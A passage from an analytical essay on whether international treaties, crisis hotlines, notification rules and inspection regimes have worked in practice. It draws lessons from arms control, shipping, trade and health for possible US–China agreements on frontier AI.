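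Most of the matched signatories had not reformed in advance. In one version of the data, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years before signing. This addresses the concern that countries reform first and sign later. It does not rule out that some governments changed their minds, perhaps under a new finance minister, and then signed and reformed in the same year. According to von Stein, the IMF also generally refused to let a country accept Article VIII while it still had restrictions. Part of the improvement in the year of signing may therefore have come from countries meeting this requirement so that they could sign. If so, the IMF did change what governments did, but more through its entry requirement than through the promise they made by signing.

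Based on this evidence, there is probably a real effect of 10 to 25 points in the first year or two, but there is little reason to expect one after five years.

### Why most states keep most treaties

Governments generally comply with the treaties they sign, and other governments rarely punish them when they don't. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars, took this as a sign that compliance depends little on punishment. They argued that states seldom break treaties to gain an advantage, and usually do so because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. This view became known as the managerial school. As remedies, they proposed better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They thought a high chance of discovery would deter even deliberate cheats,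 with or without sanctions.

Downs and colleagues, whose view is usually called the enforcement school, accept that compliance is high but think the managerial school has drawn the wrong lesson from it. In their view, states may comply so often because their treaties have little depth, meaning they require little change in behaviour.

The Cold War nuclear agreements show how shallow a famous treaty can be. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. An AI treaty could have the same weakness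 if it capped the number of training runs but not their size.

Downs and colleagues show why deeper deals need stronger enforcement, using a model of two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a deal. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Even if each threatens to retaliate for ever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent. A researcher who studied only the 5 per cent deals would see hardly any punishment and excellent compliance, and might conclude that a 50 per cent deal would work just as well.

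The history of trade agreements fits this. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a case could block the ruling, and members used authorised retaliation only once. When governments made much deeper commitments and set up the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also made retaliation automatic unless the offender stopped or provided compensation, or every member opposed retaliation. Because the two changes came together, this history cannot establish that stronger penalties made the deeper commitments possible, but negotiators evidently thought they needed both.

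The later arms agreements are harder for the enforcement school to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut warheads by 40 per cent, both without any provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that such agreements look deep only when compared with what the Soviet Union would have built had its political system survived. This is reasonable for START, which the two sides signed a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the missile treaty of 1987, although Soviet policy was already changing under Gorbachev. This argument also makes the enforcement thesis hard to test, since a deep agreement between rivals will often follow some political change that could be used to argue the agreement was not really deep.

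The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the warships of the major powers, is harder for the managerial school to explain. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, which helps explain some of the disputes about Japanese fortifications in the Pacific, but not why the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than announced. Robert Kaufman, a historian of the treaty whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew of or suspected. Better inspection would have helped it detect more violations but would not have made it more willing to act on them.

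Each school is probably right about some treaties. A poor country that fails to file a report on its wetlands may well need money and advice. The United States and China both have the capacity to regulate their AI companies, so incapacity would be an unlikely reason for either to secretly break a limit on training. Ambiguity would be a more serious problem, because terms such as "frontier model" go out of date quickly and would give a state that cheated plenty of excuses.

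### Two rules for the same oil tankers

Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994), a study of deliberate oil pollution at sea, compares two rules within one treaty system. This removes much of the selection problem, because both rules apply to the same governments and companies.

After delivering its oil, a tanker takes on seawater as ballast to stay stable on the way back. If the water goes into the cargo tanks, it mixes with leftover oil, and the cheapest way to get rid of the mixture is to pump it into the sea. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge and where. From the late 1970s, they also required equipment. New large tankers had to have tanks used only for ballast, and many older ones had to add these or install a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil.

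Tanker crews often ignored the discharge limits, but by the early 1990s well over 90 per cent of the tankers required to have the equipment had it. Shipowners had no commercial reason to want separate ballast tanks, which cost money and reduced cargo space. Washing tanks with crude oil, however, recovered oil they could sell.

A captain who broke the discharge limits could do it at night, far from land, without help. An inspector who found a slick still had to link it to a ship, and the power to prosecute often lay with the government whose flag the ship flew, which might have little interest in the case. Fines were usually small. An owner who wanted a tanker without separate tanks had to get a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. The lack of separate tanks would then be visible in every port for as long as the ship sailed. Governments could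 detain such a ship, and the delay alone could cost the owner more than a typical fine for a discharge.

The equipment rule made violations difficult to commit, while the discharge rule relied on catching and punishing people afterwards. The case supports the managerial school on transparency and the enforcement school on penalties, since port officials could see the violation and act on it. But no navy depended on how tankers carried ballast. The United States had also pressed hard for the equipment rules, so American market power may explain some of the compliance.

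### The average treaty

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the statistical evidence across fields. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman says his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

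Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that Hoffman and colleagues thought could improve results in these weaker fields. They did not reach that conclusion about transparency rules or complaint procedures. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by socialising governments into new norms rather than through slower legal processes.

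The finding about norms is mildly encouraging for forums, where officials might absorb such norms. The finding about enforcement is harder to interpret, because "enforcement" can mean very different measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a research protocol by Hoffman and others, counts public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. Two governments that would never accept fines might still accept a procedure for publishing violations.

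The review may not represent the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, because researchers evaluate the ones for which they have data. Pooling studies also cannot remove a bias that most of them share, and the Article VIII dispute shows that two analyses of the same treaty and data can differ widely. Trade and finance treaties may succeed less because of their design than because of their subject, since importers and investors notice violations quickly and have their own reasons to complain.

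Some of the most striking results are also the hardest to trust. According to *More harm than good*, a Down To Earth news report on the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. Every UN member except the United States has joined the convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members. They have to rely on when each country joined, and a government might join just as child labour is getting worse or as its statistics are improving.

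Comparing design features raises its own selection problem. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders may avoid legally stricter environmental agreements because their voters would punish them for breaking one. Strict and loose treaties would then have different members. Transparency may also look useless on average because treaties tend to use it in the hardest cases. The same bias would make enforcement look weaker than it is, so the positive finding for enforcement is more convincing than the absence of one for transparency. But governments may also accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make it look stronger than it is.

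*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's brief for policymakers based on the review, recommends enforcement mechanisms for the weaker fields. The evidence makes this worth trying, but it does not show that a government that refuses penalties today would restrain itself if a treaty included them, because that government might not join.

### Treaties about weapons and war

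In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the selection effect in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used each state's wider record of joining treaties to estimate how inclined it was to commit itself, so that they could separate that inclination from the treaty's effect. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held under a range of tests.

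The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides probably the best statistical evidence that a treaty can restrain states from acquiring a strategic technology. The evidence rests on few cases, because only a couple of dozen states have tried to get nuclear weapons. Ratification also brought inspections and often came with American protection or pressure, so the statistics cannot isolate the effect of the promise itself. The treaty also lets five states keep their weapons while the other members agree not to acquire any. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an agreement by which the United States and China kept dangerous systems from spreading to other countries. The treaty's success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is much weaker evidence that the United States and China would restrain each other.

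Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) is closer to that situation, because it concerns enemies. She studied how long peace lasted after wars between states, controlling for conditions that make renewed fighting more likely, such as an indecisive result. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers, and joint commissions where the two sides settled disputes and alleged violations. A joint commission is a standing channel between rivals, so the study gives some statistical support for channels as well as rules. But the commissions usually worked alongside other measures, and they dealt with troops and borders, which are much easier to observe than a training run.

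### What carries over to frontier AI

Mitchell's tanker study offers the most usable lesson in design. A limit on what an AI system may do after training is like a discharge limit, because a company can break it in private and an inspector has to reconstruct what happened. A rule about chips or data centres is more like a rule about tanks, because outsiders can check the equipment before anybody misuses it, and chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers could each refuse to help a violator. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie propose would work this way. The comparison is weaker for a government that makes its own chips or runs its own secret data centre, since it can order its suppliers to cooperate.

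The Article VIII studies suggest that an entry requirement could help bring about cooperation. If states had to pass an inspection or publish test results before joining an AI agreement, membership would be some evidence of their intentions, and some states might improve their practices to get in. An effect that lasted only a couple of years could still be worth having in a field that changes this fast. But Simmons's explanation depends on investors being able to see a violation and move their money. Investors would have trouble detecting a secret training run, and they might reward a company for being ahead.

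Penalties have the best statistical support of any design feature, but they are hard to arrange between two great powers. Most governments in these studies could lose something important if a stronger partner or the market as a whole penalised them. The United States and China can hurt each other through trade, but each may hesitate to do so over a violation it cannot prove publicly.

Very few of the data concern rivals who agreed to limit a technology that both considered decisive. The Washington Naval Treaty and the US–Soviet nuclear agreements are nearly the only cases, and they differ in almost every respect that a statistician would want to hold constant. The thousands of yearly observations behind the Article VIII estimates come from a dispute over foreign exchange. An AI agreement with two main parties would leave no non-members of similar power for comparison, so the statistical methods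 in this section could not measure its effect even after decades.

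## What crisis hotlines and notification agreements did in practice

Rivals have set up too few hotlines and notification rules to study statistically, but the records are often detailed. Historians can trace a message from the machine that sent it to the leader who read it, and sometimes to what he did next, but they cannot know what he would have done without it.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

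During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to send, decode and translate. Talks about a direct link had stalled before the crisis, and eight months after it the two governments signed an agreement to build one. In that agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government promises to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link is "for use in time of emergency", but the memorandum does not define an emergency or oblige anyone to send a message.

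The Moscow-Washington hotline used teletypes, which print typed text. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side translated what it received. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that the planners preferred writing to a telephone because a call made hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations more likely. Under an American procedure in the National Security Archive (1977), messages normally went through a Pentagon terminal and needed the president's approval, given directly or through one of three senior officials. Operators tested the link every hour, and the American tests included passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual.

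The leaders first used the link in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US State Department's official record, counts 20 messages in six days. According to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 8 June took 27 minutes to reach the American machine and another 16 to reach President Johnson in a quick translation. The official translation was ready two hours later.

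Johnson told Kosygin afterwards that the hotline had helped to calm the situation. Simon and Simon compared the messages with the rest of the diplomacy and could only partly confirm this. Neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the straits leading to Israel's southern port. In his first message, on 5 June, Kosygin called for peace in general terms and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders wrote the message before the war to gain time for their Arab allies, but they acknowledge that Moscow may have been behind on the news.

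The link worked best for facts that the other side could check. On 6 June, Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American planes were fighting for Israel, and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already complained to little effect, but this time the Soviet government asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that Johnson was right, and the reports stopped. Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry, so American officials went on denying the charge. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft flew towards it. Johnson told Kosygin this over the link, and Kosygin passed it on to Egypt.

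On 10 June, Kosygin used the link to threaten that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if the United States did not make Israel stop. He and Johnson exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Johnson's calm replies probably helped. But he also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, and Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights, so nobody can tell how much the messages contributed.

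The two governments disagreed about what the hotline was for. Washington had wanted to reserve it for emergencies, according to an FAS history of the negotiations. Kosygin treated it as one diplomatic tool among several, and later turned down Johnson's idea of yearly summits because Johnson could always use the hotline. The hotline was also faster than other contacts between officials. On 10 June a KGB officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but his answer came too late to matter.

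Simon and Simon count eleven episodes during the Cold War in which either side used the link. Researchers can readily access only the messages from 1967, which may not be typical.

### Routine messages between the two capitals

In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which pass on the notices that arms control treaties require. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how two American senators had first proposed centres that would also handle nuclear terrorism and discuss military doctrine, but the governments settled for a narrower role.

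The centres work differently from the hotline. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires a government that plans to launch a long-range ballistic missile to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area. The notice goes in an agreed format to the other side's centre, where staff are on duty day and night to translate it and send it to the agencies that need it. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Senior officials don't have to take part, and staff at the two centres contact each other every two hours to test the line.

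According to FAS, traffic grew from 1,800 messages under two agreements in 1988 to 15,000 under 20 agreements in 1997. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States still sent 1,182 notices under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891, both close to the figures for earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notices that June. The two centres kept testing the line and stayed committed to announcing missile launches, which shows that a channel can outlast an agreement, though with fewer messages to carry.

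Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, and Zhukov argue that the centres have reduced the risk of accidental war. They accept that message counts do not show this and that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. They rely mainly on comparing two episodes.

On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the State Department's centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Norway's notice of a 1995 research rocket launch, by contrast, reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the defence ministry or the radar crews. When Russian radar detected the rocket, President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's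 nuclear weapons.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the right people, which is likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry. But the failure in 1995 occurred within one government, after the message had crossed the border, and a new international line would not have helped if it had reached the wrong office. The 2001 case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because President Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day, and he offered help, so Moscow might have understood the alert without the message.

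The evidence favours sceptics because failures, like the one in 1995, are recorded more often than successes. When a notice prevents a misunderstanding, radar crews see a missile they expected, and nobody writes a report. The small number of proven successes is therefore not good evidence that the centres do little, but their supporters cannot count every day without a crisis as a success either.

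### Two agreements on encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships regularly bumped each other, and aircraft practised attacks on the other side's vessels. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two cases from May 1968. Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer that was trying to keep them away from a carrier. Two weeks later, a Soviet bomber making repeated close passes over an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

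The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It requires captains to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it bans aerobatics over the other side's ships and simulated attacks. Each side must warn sailors and airmen before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. According to an article by the historian Richard Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct. Officers from both navies met once a year to review the incidents.

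Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. His source is an article by a retired American admiral, not navy records, so the figure deserves some caution. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial fall over the first decade. But *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) notes that incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, and then rose again, so the number could change considerably without a treaty.

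Redden and Saunders give three reasons why both sides wanted the agreement at the time. Both sides feared that an incident could escalate, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons. Each now had spy ships and aircraft that the other could harass. Relations were also improving, and the leaders had a summit to prepare for. A Soviet interpreter said privately that his admirals worried about inexperienced captains far from home. This suggests a selection effect, since two navies that wanted fewer collisions might have had fewer even without the agreement.

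Better evidence for the agreement comes from a period when relations worsened. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the spring of 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans complained that Soviet forces had broken the rules eight times in April around the USS Harlan County. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. The Americans refused the lavish social programme, which offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

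In 1983, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, the practice stopped. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviets, and his account describes changes on both sides at a time of high tension. The effect had limits. Later that year, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with the American and Japanese search for the wreck.

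In 1998, the United States and China signed a similar agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and in 2009 Chinese vessels forced the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, to make an emergency stop. In October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and Redden and Saunders found no public data on the longer trend.

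| | US–Soviet agreement (1972) | US–China agreement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The two governments, through their navies | The two defence ministries |
| Rules for ships and aircraft | In the agreement | Mostly added in 2014 and 2015 |
| Signals between ships | Agreed within the first year | Taken from a regional code |
| Yearly talks | Continued through most crises | China broke them off several times |

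The missing rules and signals can't be the main explanation for the difference. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler notes that the later additions gave the US and China nearly everything in the 1972 agreement, yet dangerous encounters continued. Redden and Saunders had already argued in 2012 that the existing rules were sufficient if both sides wanted to follow them.

They think China often did not want to. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and threatening, while Washington considers those waters international. If close passes make such missions riskier, the United States might fly fewer of them, so the danger is useful to China. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side valued its people's lives but put national security first. The Soviet Union spied on American ships and coasts much as the Americans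 spied on it, so both could gain from protecting the practice, but China had much less to protect.

Confidentiality probably mattered too. According to Winkler, the American and Soviet navies kept their reviews confidential, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. A Chinese admiral is unlikely to make such an admission after the Pentagon has published a video of the incident. According to Pedrozo, most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

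The best evidence that political will mattered comes from the 1972 agreement itself. The agreement and its reviews were still in place when Russian jets made low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in 2016, but Russia now apparently wanted to intimidate American crews. The agreement could help two navies avoid accidents that neither wanted, but it was much less useful when one of them created danger on purpose.

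### Calls that nobody answered

The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where Chinese authorities held its crew for eleven days. American officials had trouble reaching anyone in Beijing with authority to talk. Armitage, who used the line to Moscow that September, said afterwards that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. The two sides did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September, and most military contacts stopped for more than a year.

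The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but China still sometimes declined to talk. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not join a video meeting on maritime safety and left the Americans waiting (The Diplomat, 2020). China said the two sides had not settled the agenda. It cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

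This silence has at least three possible reasons, which call for different remedies. First, Chinese officials may lack the authority to speak before the leadership has decided on a position. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above. Second, Beijing may withhold talks as a punishment, which works only if Washington values them. Third, China may believe that the fear of an accident discourages American patrols, and a dependable phone line would remove some of that fear.

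Clear instructions and regular practice could help with the first problem, but not with the other two. An officer who exchanges a test message every two hours is at his desk when a real one arrives, and doesn't need a new decision to read it. If a minister's phone rings only in a crisis, his government has to decide during the crisis whether answering would look weak. This is a good reason to send routine messages over the US–China channel for AI incidents. Contacts between less senior officials also seem to survive political disputes a little better. According to Nghien cuu Bien Dong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, China refused a meeting of defence ministers in November 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime safety talks went ahead.

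### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature five months later.

The convention applies when radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the probable cause, the weather and the likely path of the release. Each government names a contact point that is available at all hours. In the United States, reports go out through the State Department, according to the Nuclear Regulatory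 Commission's page *Treaties and Conventions*.

The duty to notify "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and the state with the most to hide is the first to judge whether its accident could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. European scientists traced the most likely source to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The levels were too low to endanger people in Europe, so it is arguable whether the duty applied. Still, the case shows that a state can stay silent even when its neighbours have detected the release, and some AI accidents would leave no evidence abroad to detect.

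### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was spreading in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. The international rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments replaced them with the International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007 and can apply to any disease.

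A health ministry has 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours through an office that is always open. It must report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The WHO can also act on rumours and press reports, and a government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

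Outbreak reporting got faster, but probably not mainly because of the new regulations. Emily Chan and colleagues found that, for outbreaks the WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009, the typical delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the delay before the public heard of it fell from 40 days to 19. Most of those years came before the regulations took effect, and news of outbreaks was also spreading online over the same period.

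The rule's most important test went badly. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the local health authority's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow but much faster than in 2003. The power to ask about rumours was useful because the WHO did not have to wait for China to volunteer the news.

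Governments have good reason to keep quiet about outbreaks. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries blocked its seafood and tourists stayed away, which is often estimated to have cost it about $770 million. An outbreak of plague in India in 1994 killed fewer than a hundred people but cost the country nearly $2 billion by some estimates. Some of these losses came from the disease itself rather than from reporting it. In 2009, several countries banned Mexican pork after Mexico reported a new strain of influenza, although the WHO said that people could not catch it from properly cooked pork.

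The clearest case is South Africa, whose scientists announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had moved to restrict travel from the region. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The regulations require governments to justify such restrictions to the WHO, but they set no penalty for giving a bad reason.

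Suppose that reporting costs a country 10 in lost trade and brings 2 in foreign help, while concealment costs 14 if others find out and nothing if they don't. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is at least 8/14, or 57 per cent. If other countries agreed in advance to milder trade restrictions that cost 6, a chance of 29 per cent would be enough. Outside monitoring can therefore make a government more willing to report, and so can restraint by the countries that receive the report.

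A government that reported an AI accident might face similar losses if other countries banned its companies' products, and it could also reveal a weakness to a rival. A reporting deadline alone would do little to reduce either risk. Governments could at least agree in advance not to use a prompt report as grounds for sanctions.

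## Inspection in arms control and tests of verification for AI

A government that reports an AI accident may reveal a weakness to a rival, and admitting inspectors may reveal many more. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state learns how to defeat the other.

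Suppose a state no longer gains by cheating once inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it, and each site they may visit adds ten percentage points to that chance. The inspectors then need access to six sites. But each visit also teaches them something about the host's defences, and after five visits their government might gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. In that case, no number of visits would both deter cheating and avoid giving the inspectors' government a reason to attack. If the host could hide its unrelated secrets well enough to make eight visits safe, six, seven or eight visits would each meet both conditions.

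Without this trade-off, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With full access, inspectors would notice a violation at once, and the other side could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would be no worse off militarily, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming until then. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm. Immediate detection offers less protection in an AI pause, because a state that has stopped its own training may need months to restart. The model also leaves out false alarms, which AI monitors would produce.

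### How the trade-off shaped past agreements

Spying was enough to verify some agreements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Spying worked less well for cruisers, and Japanese ones broke the Washington treaty largely unnoticed. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its military stocks were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

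In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the two sides settled for inspectors at one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. The Americans knew some violations could go undetected.

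Both the sensor and a change in Soviet leaders' views made the trade-off milder. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders who already wanted the treaty may have found that easier to believe, so the selection effect is hard to rule out here.

The later START treaties on long-range weapons used similar methods. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, but the host first covered the warheads to hide their design. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The covers still hid the warheads' design, but the war in Ukraine had made visits to the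 bases look dangerous. President Putin complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help, and said it made no sense to admit American inspectors at such a time.

The worst outcome was in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. It was most protective of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman think the two sides would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened the regime. This is a strong claim, since the United States had other reasons to want Saddam gone,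 but he and his officials discuss this threat on captured tapes. If a government refused to open a data centre to inspectors, its rival would also have to work out whether it was hiding a violation or protecting its own security.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. It bans germ weapons but allows work on vaccines and treatments, which can involve the same germs and equipment. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, using a network of civilian institutes as cover. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause only in 1992.

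Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch determined cheats. A laboratory that makes weapons can be small and look like any other, so inspectors would have to visit many places and look closely at each. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because Moscow would probably have refused any that could find it.

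Before 1991, inspectors from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, mostly checked declared nuclear material at declared sites in Iraq. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at a complex the agency had been visiting regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare much more of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit further locations at 24 hours' notice and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The host may still cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one for lessons that AI inspectors could use. Iraq's example suggests that they should not inspect only the data centres a government has declared.

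### What an AI inspector would have to check

Training a frontier model is a bit like building missiles, since it takes a large plant full of equipment that few factories can make. Using a finished model is more like growing germs, because a copy needs far less equipment and harmful use can look like ordinary use. The same chips also do much civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states may want to curb a military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the technology.

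An AI agreement could cap a country's computing capacity or the size of a training run. It could also require certain results on safety tests, or safeguards on models that the public uses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how inspectors could check such rules. They considered only computing work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

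Suppose two governments agree that no company may widely release a model until tests show it would not help someone build a biological weapon. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, an inspector has to establish that the company is running the same model that was tested, and that this model really passed. The inspector also has to establish that the company is not secretly running another model in a data centre inspectors know about, and that there are no data centres they don't know about.

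A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of secret data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 per cent. As the theory section showed, that could be more than enough to deter cheating if the gain is small, but far too little if it is large.

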